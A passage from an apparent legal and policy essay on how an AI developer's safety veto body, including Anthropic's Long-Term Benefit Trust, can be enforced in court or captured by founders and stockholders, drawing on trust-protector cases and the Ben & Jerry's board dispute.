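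The utility's customers have no comparable right because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the PBC form does not make directors directly accountable to them. If an attack poisoned the water, the victims could sue Tarnbrook for negligence or over a defective product, but only after the harm, and the safety body's vote would be at most evidence. If Tarnbrook were listed, the utility's manager could buy $2 million of its stock and sue as a stockholder.

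The safety body may also have trouble establishing its right to sue. Suppose Tarnbrook's directors release the model without asking for its consent. Delaware courts treat a certificate of incorporation as a contract among the company, its directors and its stockholders, and the safety body's five members are none of these. They could argue that their veto implies a right to defend it in court, but they would have to win that argument before the court considered the release. The LTBT's trustees are better placed because they hold a share. Tarnbrook's founders should have given the safety body the right to sue in its own name, with the company paying its lawyers.

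### The LTBT's enforcers

Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the LTBT, but did not say how much stock a group needed. Sharma found the threshold in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Outside stockholders must hold at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a full year before they sue, and keep it until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special Class F share and shares that the trustees own. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share have separate rights to enforce the trust.

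If every share carried a vote, a 10% stake at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would cost $150 billion, or 75,000 times what section 367 requires. The real figure is lower because non-voting shares should not count. But leaving them out could also exclude some large investors, since Anthropic says the holders of its non-voting Class N stock are mainly strategic business partners. A fund that first invested at the November 2026 listing cannot qualify until November 2027. A group that qualifies could also lose its standing partway through the case. If it held 10.4% and the company issued 5% more voting shares to others, its stake would fall to 9.9%, ending the case unless the agreement protects against dilution.

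The high threshold sensibly prevents an investor from buying a small stake and suing the trustees whenever a safety measure costs money. But it also shuts out a pension fund that thinks the trustees are too lax.

Nearly everyone who can enforce the trust is someone the trust is supposed to restrain. Suppose trustees operating under the LTBT's terms removed two of Tarnbrook's directors to delay the model, losing $300 million in sales. The founders and large stockholders would have a motive to sue, and they would have an argument because the trust's purpose includes profit. If the trustees instead did nothing about a release they had never looked into, the stockholders would expect to make money from it and have little reason to complain.

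The company is poorly placed to sue in either case, because its board would make the decision and the trust elects most of the board. A director who voted to sue the trustees might lose her seat. The founders might sue a trust that neglected safety, since they created it to protect the mission. But they also run the company, so they would be suing the trustees for failing to stop the founders' own release.

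That leaves a dissenting trustee, who needs no stock to sue and may know what went wrong. But she would have to find the money for lawyers, and when her one-year term ended, the colleagues she had sued would decide whether to reappoint her.

Because Delaware now makes an enforcer a fiduciary by default, a stockholder who enforced the LTBT might have to act for the trust's purpose rather than for the share price. The trust agreement may exclude that duty, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to an investor with a large stake. Angry stockholders may not need to sue if they can gather enough votes to change the trust's terms. On the whole, the enforcement terms protect investors against an overactive trust much better than they protect the public against a passive one.

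### What a court asks about a veto

If somebody with standing sues, the court will review how the body used its discretion, but it will not decide for itself whether the release should go ahead. It will ask whether the body used the power for its proper purpose, considered what was relevant and nothing else, acted honestly, and reached a conclusion that a reasonable person in that position could reach. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (2000), the trustees of an English pension scheme had spent a surplus on current employees and given nothing to pensioners. The ombudsman thought this unfair, but the Court of Appeal held that he could not overturn the decision for that reason, because trustees who consider the right things may prefer some beneficiaries to others.

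Suppose Tarnbrook's members refuse consent because they put the chance of a $50 billion attack at 1 in 100. The company's expert testifies that it is 1 in 300, which makes the expected loss about $167 million, less than the cost of waiting. Even if the judge finds the expert more convincing, the refusal should stand, because reasonable people could have believed the members' estimate. The company would have a better case if the minutes showed that the members had misread 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 100 and nobody had checked.

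Courts show the same restraint when the body consents to a release. A judge can't overturn the consent just because she would have refused it, so founders should not rely on the courts to correct a timid safety body. Plaintiffs will also struggle to prove a flaw in the members' reasoning if the members never gave reasons.

### Approval in advance

English trustees facing a hard decision can go to court before they act. In *Public Trustee v Cooper*, which he decided in 1999, Mr Justice Hart described four kinds of case:

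- The trustees ask whether they have the power to do something.
- They have the power and have decided how to use it, but the decision is so momentous that they want the court's approval, or "blessing".
- They hand the decision over to the court, for example because they have a conflict of interest.
- Somebody attacks what they have already done.

When trustees ask a court to bless a decision, the judge asks whether they reached it honestly, whether reasonable trustees could have reached it, and whether a conflict of interest affected it. The judge does not ask whether it was the best decision. If the trustees have told the court everything important, its approval generally protects them from a later claim by the beneficiaries.

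*A v C* made it more natural for protectors to ask courts to approve their decisions, as trustees do, because someone could later challenge a protector's decision to refuse on the merits. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse?* (2026) reports that a Guernsey protector obtained approval in 2026 for its plan to replace a trustee with one based in the UK, which would make the trusts liable to UK tax. But the firm expects requests to approve a veto to remain rare, because a veto is seldom momentous and the trustee might fight the application to defend its own proposal, exposing the protector to legal costs and embarrassment. The firm thinks protectors will more often consent to a momentous decision on condition that the trustee gets the court's approval.

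Tarnbrook's members might be tempted to do the same with a risky release. This would protect them well but hardly protect the public, since the judge would ask only whether a reasonable body could have approved the model. The idea also fits American law less well, because the Restatement allows trustees to ask for instructions when there is reasonable doubt about their powers or duties. That test applies more naturally to what a clause means than to how likely a cyberattack is.

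The members could make better use of a court between releases. They could ask whether they may consider a competitor's plans, or how broad their role is. No release would be on hold, so a six-month hearing would do little harm. Someone would have to argue the public's side, because otherwise the judge would hear only from the company and the members.

### How Delaware reviews the board

Section 365(b), the safe harbour for informed and disinterested PBC directors, gives even more protection to the directors who vote for a release. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes the stockholders' allegations in *Drakes Landing*, the case about the student lender MPower, which might have worried a court reviewing an ordinary sale of control. Two lenders could turn their debt into stock at $2.25 a share, well below the price in the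 company's 2021 financing. One of them had chosen two of MPower's nine directors. The plaintiffs also said that the company's own lawyer and chief executive had recommended a stockholder vote, which never took place.

None of this was enough, because the plaintiffs had to allege facts that took the decision outside the safe harbour. They conceded that the committee members who approved the deal had no conflicts, and their objection to the search for other offers concerned only the stockholders' money. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file it again.

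The decision left open the possibility of closer review when directors sell control of a PBC. In an ordinary corporation, the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 takeover case, requires directors selling control to seek the best price, and courts also examine the sale more closely than usual. PBC directors need not seek the best price, but the court suggested that a modified form of the closer review, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might still apply to them. It left the question undecided because the plaintiffs would have lost either way. A model release is not a sale of control, so this form of review probably would not help Tarnbrook's stockholders.

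According to Morrison Foerster, a plaintiff who claims a PBC director was uninformed must allege an unreasonable failure to learn about "all three" interests. If that means a failure on each of them, directors who studied the sales forecast would escape the claim even if they had never asked about the water utilities. Courts have yet to settle the point, but the better reading is that an unreasonable failure on any one interest is enough, because a director cannot balance an interest she knows nothing about.

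The safe harbour covers directors, including those the LTBT elects. It does not mention outsiders with a veto. If Tarnbrook's five members take on some of the board's duties under section 141(a), they could argue that they get the same protections, but the certificate should say so.

| Decision under challenge | What a Delaware court would probably ask | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The board votes for release | Were the directors conflicted or uninformed, or was the decision waste? | The challenger |
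| Members who owe fiduciary duties give or refuse consent | Did they act honestly, reasonably, for the proper purpose and on relevant grounds? | Usually the challenger |
| A trust removes directors to stop a release | Did it pursue a proper end in good faith and by reasonable means? | The trust |

A court would scrutinize a trust that tries to stop a release more closely than a board that votes for one. This makes sense in an ordinary company, where stockholders elect directors to run the business and a court should be wary of anyone who interferes. It works badly for a safety trust, which the founders created to interfere when necessary.

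### A body created by statute

If a legislature created the safety body, people outside the company might find it easier to sue. In England, a challenger needs only a sufficient interest in the decision. In a 1994 case, Greenpeace challenged permits for a nuclear reprocessing plant at Sellafield. The judge accepted its standing partly because it had about 2,500 supporters in the area, but Greenpeace lost on the merits.

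American federal courts are stricter because they require an actual or imminent injury to the person who sues. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an environmental group needed to show more than that some of its hundreds of thousands of members would probably be harmed. The utility's customers would have the same difficulty. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that hits 50 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. The chance that it hits any particular system is then 1 in 100,000, so a federal judge would be unlikely to consider the injury imminent. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so a state legislature could let utilities or residents sue there.

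A public body would also have to explain its decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned a federal agency's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, partly because the agency had not explained why it rejected a requirement for airbags alone. A statutory safety body that approved Tarnbrook's model without discussing the water systems would risk having its approval overturned in the same way. A private body with the same evidence could probably give no explanation and still be legally safe.

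### Remedies and their timing

If a challenge to a refusal succeeds, the court would set the refusal aside and normally send the question of whether to release the model back to the members, who could refuse again on better grounds. Setting aside a consent achieves little once the company has published the model's weights.

A court can stop a release beforehand with an injunction, an order to do or not do something. To get one before trial in Delaware, a plaintiff must show that it has a reasonable chance of winning, that without the order there would be harm money could not repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm the order would do. Irreparable harm should be easy to show for a model that nobody can recall. But the plaintiff must also put up security for the company's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. Tarnbrook expects to earn $100 million a month, so it could ask for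 about $70 million in security for a three-week order. A judge could set a lower figure, but even $7 million would stop most nonprofits from seeking the order.

Delaware's Court of Chancery is fast for a court. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the judge scheduled the trial for October. Musk's case against OpenAI, by contrast, took 21 months from complaint to verdict. Chancery can hear emergency requests within days, but the members might consent at noon and the company might publish the weights that evening, before anyone outside had heard of the vote.

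Removing a member affects only later decisions, though a court should remove one who hid a conflict of interest. Five experts could not pay damages for $300 million in lost sales, let alone $50 billion of harm, and people outside the company would probably have no claim against them anyway.

#### Exculpation and indemnity

An exculpation clause frees a fiduciary from paying damages for some breaches of duty. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the English Court of Appeal allowed a clause that excused even gross negligence but held that no clause could excuse dishonesty. The Uniform Trust Code also bars clauses that excuse reckless indifference to a trust's purposes. A Delaware trust, by contrast, can leave a trustee liable only for wilful misconduct. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a PBC's certificate excuse directors for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. That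 section covers only directors and some officers, so Tarnbrook's five members would need a clause of their own.

The founders should choose the Uniform Trust Code's limit. Under the Delaware trust rule, a member who consented without opening the test report could defend herself by saying she was lazy but intended no wrong. The founders should fear that kind of indifference, and making members liable for it will not deter careful people from serving. The clause should excuse members only from damages, so that a court can still stop or undo a decision.

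An indemnity is a promise to cover the members' legal costs and liabilities. This promise comes from the company the members restrain, which might be slow to pay the lawyers of a member who had just blocked its best product. The certificate should require the company to pay legal bills as they arrive, regardless of how the member voted, and to buy insurance from an outside insurer.

### Choices for the drafter

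Founders first need to name an enforcer with no financial interest in the company, such as a university institute. The enforcer needs a budget that the company cannot cut and a right to see the safety body's papers. It should be able to challenge the safety body's consents as well as its refusals, but only on grounds a court would consider, because an enforcer that could reargue the merits would become a second safety body. Founders can't make an attorney general take on the job by writing it into a certificate, but they can offer one a contract with rights to information and enforcement, as OpenAI did.

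Arbitration could be much faster than a court. At the Olympic Games, a special panel of the Court of Arbitration for Sport normally decides disputes within 24 hours, because athletes need a ruling before they compete. Tarnbrook could appoint three arbitrators in advance, let them see the confidential attack results and give them seven days to rule. The founders should put these terms in an agreement that the company, the members and the enforcer all sign, because Delaware's corporation law does not let a certificate of incorporation keep disputes about a company's internal affairs out of the state's courts. Stockholders who did not sign the agreement could probably still sue there.

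If the members published their reasons, people outside the company could see whether there was anything to challenge. The members could release a one-page summary when they vote, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They might write more cautiously if they knew a plaintiff would read it, but they would also find it harder to consent without a reason.

These measures will often come too late unless the release waits for them. Tarnbrook's certificate could provide that consent takes effect after five days. If the enforcer filed a challenge within that time, the model would stay unreleased until the arbitrators ruled, for up to seven more days. Nobody would have to put up security. A refusal needs no such provision because the model is already on hold.

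At $100 million a month, the full twelve days would cost Tarnbrook about $40 million in sales. If the members were right that an early release carries an expected loss of $500 million, the delay would be worth its cost to society as long as it had at least an 8% chance of preventing that release. The company could save most of the first five days by giving the enforcer the test results at the same time as the members, so that the enforcer could prepare any challenge while the members deliberated.

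## Capture through the powers to appoint, remove and override

Giving an enforcer five days to challenge a release protects nobody if Tarnbrook's directors can replace the members who refused, or delete the clause that let them refuse. A veto is captured when the people it is supposed to restrain control it, which can happen without a bribe or a breach of duty. A chief executive who keeps recommending agreeable people may end up with a safety body that never refuses anything, even though each member votes honestly.

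### How a company can take back a veto

Choosing the members is the least conspicuous way to capture such a body. Tarnbrook's one-sentence clause does not specify who appoints or replaces the five members. If the board has that power, it can fill each seat with a respected expert who shares its appetite for risk.

Removal works faster than appointment. Three of the members want to refuse consent and two would give it, so the board needs to change only one vote. If the board can dismiss members at will, hinting at dismissal may be enough to change that vote.

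A vacant seat affects the vote count just as a recusal does. It makes a release harder at Tarnbrook, but it would help the company if the body had only a right to halt.

A company can also wear members down by limiting the body's funding and information. It can cut the budget for outside engineers, or take two weeks to answer each question from members who have other jobs. This is hard to prove because each delay has an innocent explanation.

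The most direct route is to amend the terms. Under Delaware's default rule, the board proposes a change to the certificate of incorporation and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. Unless the certificate forbids it, they can approve in writing, without a meeting. Suppose Tarnbrook's founders and one investor hold 55% of the votes. The directors could receive a refusal on Monday, delete the veto on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday. The five members would have no vote because they own no stock. A court might disapprove of the timing, but someone would have to go to court by Wednesday to try to stop the release.

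Giving the safety body a special share would help protect its veto, because Delaware lets a class of stock vote separately on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights. A merger may avoid that vote. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), a company planned to merge into its own shell subsidiary, which would have eliminated the rights of its preferred stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court gave them a separate vote, but only because the certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If a founder leaves out those words, a merger may eliminate the veto without the safety body's separate vote.

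### The settlor who made himself protector

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank, once one of Russia's largest private banks. It collapsed in 2010, and its liquidator claimed he owed more than $1 billion. He left Russia in January 2011. That December, a New Zealand trust took ownership of Old Battersea House, a London property that had cost £12 million (Birss 2017, *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others*). Four more New Zealand trusts held other assets.

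Pugachev had formally given the house to a trust, with a New Zealand company as trustee. The people who might benefit included Pugachev, his partner Alexandra Tolstoy and his children. As the first protector, he had to consent before the trustee could pay out money, make investments, exclude beneficiaries or change the deed. He could also remove trustees without cause (Addleshaw Goddard, *The Pugachev tale*).

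The liquidator argued that Pugachev still owned everything in the trusts. Birss, a High Court judge in London, began with the wording of the deeds and concluded that Pugachev's powers as protector were personal, so he could use them selfishly. He could veto every payment to his family and replace any trustee who resisted him, until he found one that would give him the property. Someone who has that much power over property, and no duty to use it for others, has not really given it away. HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017) describes the result as five bare trusts, meaning the trustees merely held the assets for Pugachev. His creditors could therefore reach them.

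Birss would also have declared the trusts shams, even though the trustee was an independent professional trust company. IFC Review's *Trusts, control freakery and the dangerous game of shams* reports that Pugachev had never meant to give up control, and that Birss treated the company as sharing that intention because its principal had recklessly failed to notice it.

Under the trust deeds, Pugachev would automatically cease to be protector if he was "under a disability", which included facing creditors' claims, and his son Victor would replace him. Mondaq's *The purgative effect of the Pugachev judgment* reports that Birss saw this as an attempt to make the trusts judgment-proof and refused to accept it.

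Who held the powers mattered a great deal. Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts* notes that the result might have been different if a third party had been protector. Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* makes the wider point that identical powers can be personal for one protector and fiduciary for another. A founder therefore cannot show that a safety body is independent by copying the wording of one that is. If Tarnbrook's chief executive could appoint and dismiss the five members at will, he would in effect control their consent, even with the consent clause unchanged.

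The analogy is limited because Birss was deciding who owned property, and no court is likely to hold that a captured safety body "belongs" to the developer. But regulators, investors and judges would have little reason to give the body's consent any weight.

### The settlors who said their hands were tied

Denyse and Michael Anderson sold investments in late-night television advertisements for products such as talking pet tags and water-filled dumbbells. The investments were part of a scheme that used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. The Andersons' company raised at least $13 million and kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sued in April 1998, and a court ordered the Andersons to bring their foreign assets home.

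Some of the money was in a trust the Andersons had set up in the Cook Islands in 1995, with themselves and a local company, AsiaCiti, as trustees. Under the deed, if there was an "event of duress", such as a foreign court order, the Andersons would cease to be trustees and AsiaCiti would have to keep the money offshore. According to *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (Wiggins, 1999), the Andersons faxed AsiaCiti in May 1998 asking for the assets, and AsiaCiti removed them as trustees and refused. They tried appointing their children, but AsiaCiti removed the children too. The Andersons then told the judge that they could not obey him.

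The judge did not believe them and held them in contempt of court. They went into custody in June and stayed about six months. The FTC (1998) put the sum they had failed to return at almost $1.3 million.

The Andersons' impossibility defence failed on appeal because they were also the trust's protectors. Anyone who pleads impossibility must prove it "categorically and in detail", according to Casebriefs' *Federal Trade Commission v. Affordable Media, LLC*, and the Andersons could not. As protectors they could appoint new trustees, and the deed made the duress clause subject to the protectors' powers, so they could have overcome AsiaCiti's refusal. They had tried to resign as protectors after the FTC drew attention to the role, and the appeal court took this as a sign that they knew the powers it gave them.

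The court distinguished protectors who can appoint trustees, and so can often force them to repatriate money, from protectors who hold only vetoes and cannot. For an AI developer, this means that the power to choose a safety body's members may give more control over the body than a seat on it. If Tarnbrook's executives could replace the members, they could hardly claim in court after an attack that someone else had decided on the release.

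A court can recognize that an arrangement exists only on paper and still need years to undo its effects. The Andersons' trust kept their money offshore while they were in jail. The FTC had to sue AsiaCiti separately in the Cook Islands and recovered about $1.2 million only in December 2002, according to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*.

### When a court removes a protector

Courts can also remove an unfit protector. In *In the Matter of the A and B Trusts* (2012), the Royal Court of Jersey removed a protector whose relationship with the beneficiaries had broken down. He saw himself as the guardian of a dead settlor's wishes. The court thought he had misunderstood the role, because a protector should see that trustees consider the settlor's wishes but should not enforce those wishes.

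The court treated its power to remove a protector as part of its general power to supervise trusts, much like its power to remove a trustee. Under the leading case on trustees, *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the test is the beneficiaries' welfare, and friction alone does not justify removal. An unpopular protector who does the job properly should therefore keep the role.

Members of a safety body at an AI developer could easily repeat the Jersey protector's mistake, because they may admire the founders and know them well. A member who votes as she thinks the founders would want gives them control of her vote, even if they never ask for it. The case also bears on whether stockholders need a power to override a safety body. Stockholders have less need to remove dishonest or incompetent members themselves if a court can do it, provided that someone has standing to ask the court.

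### Who chooses the LTBT's trustees

Anthropic's board chose the LTBT's first five trustees after a year-long search, because a new trust has no members to choose them. Only one of the five, Neil Buddy Shah, was still in office in October 2026, so the board's choices now matter mostly through the successors those trustees picked.

The serving trustees elect their successors. According to Morley and colleagues, they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The company cannot veto a candidate, but busy trustees may well drop one the chief executive dislikes, and outsiders would never know. The consultation is also circular, since the trustees elect most of the directors who advise them on choosing trustees.

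Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reassess them. This is a sensible way to deal with a trustee who has stopped reading the board papers, but it also makes every trustee depend on the others for reappointment each year. Three trustees who agreed with management could remove the other two within twelve months by not reappointing them, without accusing them of anything.

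Vacancies make capture easier. Between Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure in August 2026 and Christopher Stubbs's arrival in October, the trust had three members. If trustees decide by a majority of those in office, two people could have chosen both successors.

The trust has also been slow to fill seats on the company's board. According to loops, the seat that was vacant in early October had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. Anthropic's prospectus says the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That phrase includes vacant seats, so the statement stays true even while a vacancy leaves the trust without a majority of the votes.

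Contracts can also restrict appointments. The charter mentioned a voting agreement that the trust seemed to be a party to, and loops pointed out that this agreement might bind the trust's choice of directors. Anthropic had not published the agreement at that time.

These terms leave the LTBT far more independent than Pugachev's trustees were. No executive is a trustee, and under the published terms no executive can dismiss one. The pressure on trustees is softer and comes mainly from consultation and annual reappointment. The greater danger is the power to change the trust's terms.

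### The override before the listing

Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds on the site in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

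From November 2025, changing the trust's rights in that certificate required one of two votes:

- at least 85% of the company's voting power, leaving out the trust's own Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock;
- at least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

The thresholds had been lower for the previous year. Either 75% of the voting power or a simple majority of each of the three groups was enough.

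To stop an override, opponents would have to block both routes. If the company had 1 billion votes, the first route would need 850 million of them, so holders of more than 150 million, or 15%, could block it by voting no or not voting. To block the second, opponents would also need more than 25% of the founders' stock, more than half of the Series A or more than 25% of the other voting preferred.

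If the other voting preferred stock carried 600 million of the billion votes, an investor holding 160 million of those 600 million would have 16% of all the votes and about 27% of the group's, enough to block both routes. If the group carried 700 million votes, the same investor would have 23% of them and would need allies to block the second route. The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. If they held equal amounts of the voting common stock, any two of them together would have 29% of the founders' group and could block the second route, but not the first.

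Amazon and Google held no voting shares when Anthropic discussed the matter in 2024, so their large investments would not have counted towards either vote.

Amending this part of the certificate also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two could block an amendment, and the trust elects four of the seven. This looks like strong protection, but Stein-Perlman warned that it might not cover changes to the trust agreement, which was then secret. Loops read a later version of the certificate, from September 2026, and found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust. Loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement.

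The two readings are mostly consistent. Stockholders could not easily remove the share's powers, but they might change the trust that holds it, for instance by replacing the trustees. That would give someone else control of the board without amending the certificate, much as the Andersons could have replaced AsiaCiti without rewriting their deed.

### The founders' and employees' shares

The November 2026 listing gave the founders much more power over stockholder votes. Their Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and issuing more stock to the public cannot dilute that percentage. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her equity, but doing so will not reduce the Class F vote.

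A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the share, which means four while all seven remain and two if only three remain. According to Lichtenberg, if no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so a 60 to 40 split among the public would also be the split for the whole company. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days.

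Employees other than the founders get Class E stock, which has votes but no claim on the company's money. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the stock would break ties on some corporate issues. According to Popular AI, holders of the stock vote on specified protections.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The cover page partly supports this reading by confirming that the founders hold a majority on general matters and that the employees' stock will vote "only on certain limited matters". But it also generally reserves the election and removal of the Class T directors to the trust, so the founders cannot overrule the trust in an ordinary stockholder vote, however many employees agree with them. They would need a special vote to change the trust's terms,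 and the cover page doesn't give the threshold for that vote or the employees' part in it. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but confirming it would require the exact voting rules from the charter and the trust agreement.

If the old 85% rule still applied and counted the Class F share, nobody could override the trust without the founders, because the other stockholders together have only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 34.9 points to override it, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Under the arrangement Mowshowitz describes, they would have to persuade their own staff instead of the public.

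This protects the trust from hostile funds, which could not gain the power to override it no matter how much stock they bought. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, so giving them that power comes close to the definition of capture.

Whether employees would restrain the founders is hard to predict. Many AI researchers care about safety and would notice if the founders abandoned it. But they also own stock and work for the founders, who can change who votes by choosing whom to hire. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

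### A failsafe or a leash

The LTBT's designers defended the override by saying that nobody had tried such a trust before. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that also protects stockholders. Anthropic said that people rarely get something like this right at the first attempt. It wanted a structure that people could repair but could not easily undo when the stakes were high, so it made the required majorities rise over time.

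In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued that trustees who expect to lose their powers for displeasing stockholders may never displease them, so the override could constrain trustees without being used. He also took Anthropic's refusal to publish the override thresholds as a sign that they were weak. That inference did not hold up very well, and after seeing the numbers he tentatively concluded that they were reasonable. He never claimed that the trust should have as much power as possible.

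One reader replied that "powerless" was too strong a word unless a simple majority could overrule the trust. The reader compared the trust to an American president, whose veto is real even though Congress can override it. Another reader answered that a president facing a disciplined, hostile supermajority effectively has no veto.

Congress has overridden only about 7% of presidents' regular vetoes, which seems to support the first reader's view. However, members of Congress represent different parties and places, while stockholders mostly want the same thing. An 85% threshold, which is a high barrier when stockholders disagree, is much easier to reach when a refusal has just cost all of them money.

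Jesse Fried, whose Harvard paper with Idan Reiter compares mission guardians, thinks the override makes the LTBT workable. He calls it a kill switch, and told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if investors strongly disliked a plan, he would expect that "the guardians will back off". Stein-Perlman, who feared this outcome, largely agrees with Fried about how the override affects trustees but disagrees about whether that effect is good.

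Fried's argument is strongest where guardians are reckless or serve a cause of their own, and much weaker where they are right and the investors are impatient. The override works the same way in both cases. His comparison also dates from June 2026. If the founders now control the override, it protects investors only when the founders agree with them.

The designers are right that a new institution needs some way to correct its mistakes. But most of the cases that justify a failsafe involve dishonesty, incapacity or neglect, and a court can deal with those, as the Jersey court did. A good-faith refusal to approve one model is different, because if stockholders could quickly override it, the trustees' veto would be only advisory.

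### Terms that make capture harder

Founders can choose among several protections, which work against different routes to capture.

| Term | What it prevents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Replacing the whole body at once | One new member may change a close vote |
| Removal only for cause | Dismissing a member for her vote | The appointer can simply not renew a short term |
| Outside appointers | The company choosing its own overseers | Appointers may be slow, or open to influence |
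| Delayed amendments | Changing the rules to release one model | Repairs to bad rules take longer too |

The US Federal Reserve staggers its governors' fourteen-year terms so that one expires every two years. If Tarnbrook's five members had five-year terms with one expiring each year, an appointer would need up to three years to fill a majority of the seats. But staggering protects a divided body much less than a united one. Two of Tarnbrook's members already favour release, so a single appointment could give the company its third vote.

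Removal for cause needs a definition of cause and somebody neutral to apply it. Tarnbrook's certificate could limit cause to dishonesty, an undisclosed conflict of interest, long absence or serious neglect, and state that a vote cast in good faith is never cause. Arbitrators could decide disputed cases. This protection works best when members serve a single long term, and does little when terms last one year, because a member's opponents can wait for the term to end.

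Giving outsiders the power to appoint members reduces the risk of capture. Thomson Reuters has a separate company whose trustees guard the news agency's independence, and judges of the European Court of Human Rights have sat on the committee that helps select the trustees. Tarnbrook could let a scientific academy, a university institute and an association of water utilities each choose one member, and those three members would choose the other two. No single appointer would then control a majority. The certificate should let the remaining members fill a seat if its appointer fails to act for 60 days. It should also set minimum qualifications, because some appointers will pick famous people who know little about AI.

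Delayed amendments seem the most valuable of the four, because without them stockholders can remove the other three. The delay need not be long. Tarnbrook's engineers could remove most of the risk in three months. If an override took six months to take effect, the company could release the model sooner by fixing it and would have little reason to attack the safety body.

If the members were wrong and would not change their minds, a six-month delay could cost Tarnbrook $600 million in sales. A twelve-month delay would double that and do little more to encourage repairs. Founders whose models need longer safety work would have to choose a longer period. Dishonest or incapable members should not benefit from any delay, since arbitrators or a court could remove them at once.

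Tarnbrook could put the rule in its certificate as follows:

> No change that weakens the safety body's powers or shortens a member's term takes effect until six months after the stockholders approve it. This applies whether the change is made by amendment, merger, transfer of a model to another company, or any other means. The company must publish the proposed change on the day the board adopts it.

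The founders should protect this clause with the same delay, or the stockholders could delete it first and the veto the next day.

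## What happened when company guardians used their powers

Most of the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, were gone within about six weeks after the company's new owner changed its bylaws in December 2025. A six-month delay on amendments would have given them time to go to court. They had been mission guardians, people who can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes and who choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter know of only two other groups like this at companies whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. One is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has had no public fight with investors. The other is the OpenAI board, which dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back five days later.

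### The board Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with progressive causes. By 1999 the stock had lost nearly half its peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board of eleven directors and appointed only two of them. The other nine, called "Class I" directors, elected one another, and only a majority of the Class I directors could remove one of their group.

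The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. A majority of directors could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way they reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. This veto covered only a few subjects. Unilever kept control of everything else, including money, operations and the choice of chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately answered.

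For two decades the board and Unilever argued mostly in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, under a licence that also covered territory Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told management to plan how to end sales in Israeli settlements there. In May 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

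A partial withdrawal was hardly possible. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location, so Zinger could not refuse the settlements while supplying the rest of Israel. The announcement nevertheless said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added those words against the wishes of the board, which could decide what the brand stood for but did not control its website.

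At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the stock. Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and to its chief executive's decision to retire in 2022, but these are weaker evidence. The headline of the news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Their source for the retirement links it to Unilever's failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and to the arrival of an activist investor. That investor had urged the chief executive to end the boycott, so the ice cream dispute may have played some part.

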